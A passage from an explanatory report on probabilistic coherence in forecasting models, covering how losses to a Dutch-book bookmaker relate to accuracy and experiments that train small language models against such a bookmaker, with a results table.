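How much a model lost from a disagreement depended mainly on its accuracy and was uncorrelated with its incoherence. Two of the eight models were about equally incoherent, but one lost more than eight times as much from a disagreement as the other. Accurate models were also sometimes incoherent. On real datasets, TabPFN was the most accurate model in seven cases out of eight, but on the classification tasks it was at least ten times as incoherent, by the researchers' measure, as a simpler and generally less accurate method. The strong correlation among language models may therefore not hold for other kinds of model, and choosing a forecaster by its coherence alone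 would be risky.

### Training models to avoid Dutch books

Dragonevskiy tried to reduce incoherence by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters against a bookmaker. The model lost points in proportion to the bookmaker's guaranteed profit from two kinds of bets: bets on a claim and its negation, and bets on the same claim in two formats. In the first experiment, training almost eliminated the profit from bets on a claim and its negation, but half of the runs went wrong. Some models gave everything a probability of 0.5, which is safe from these bets but useless. Others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little relation to whether the claims were true.

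The second experiment added a penalty for inaccuracy on known facts. The table compares ten runs of this training with ten runs of training on the facts alone, and gives profits per dollar staked.

| | Facts only | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on a claim and its negation (median) | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit on one claim in two formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit on chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C" (mean) | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
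| Correct answers on new facts | 83% | 85% |

Neither kind of training included bets on the chains, so the improvement on them suggests that the model learned more than the patterns it trained on. A further experiment kept the accuracy penalty but left out the bookmaker. The profit on negations fell to 0.118, but the profit on claims in two formats did not fall, so the bookmaker was responsible for the improvement on those claims.

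The method worked less well on a model with 7 billion parameters. The profit on negations fell to zero, but one run in four lost most of its accuracy on facts. These are one author's experiments on small models, so others need to repeat them. A low profit for the bookmaker can also be misleading, because profit doesn't measure accuracy. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter model had almost no incoherence within a single format, largely because it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1.
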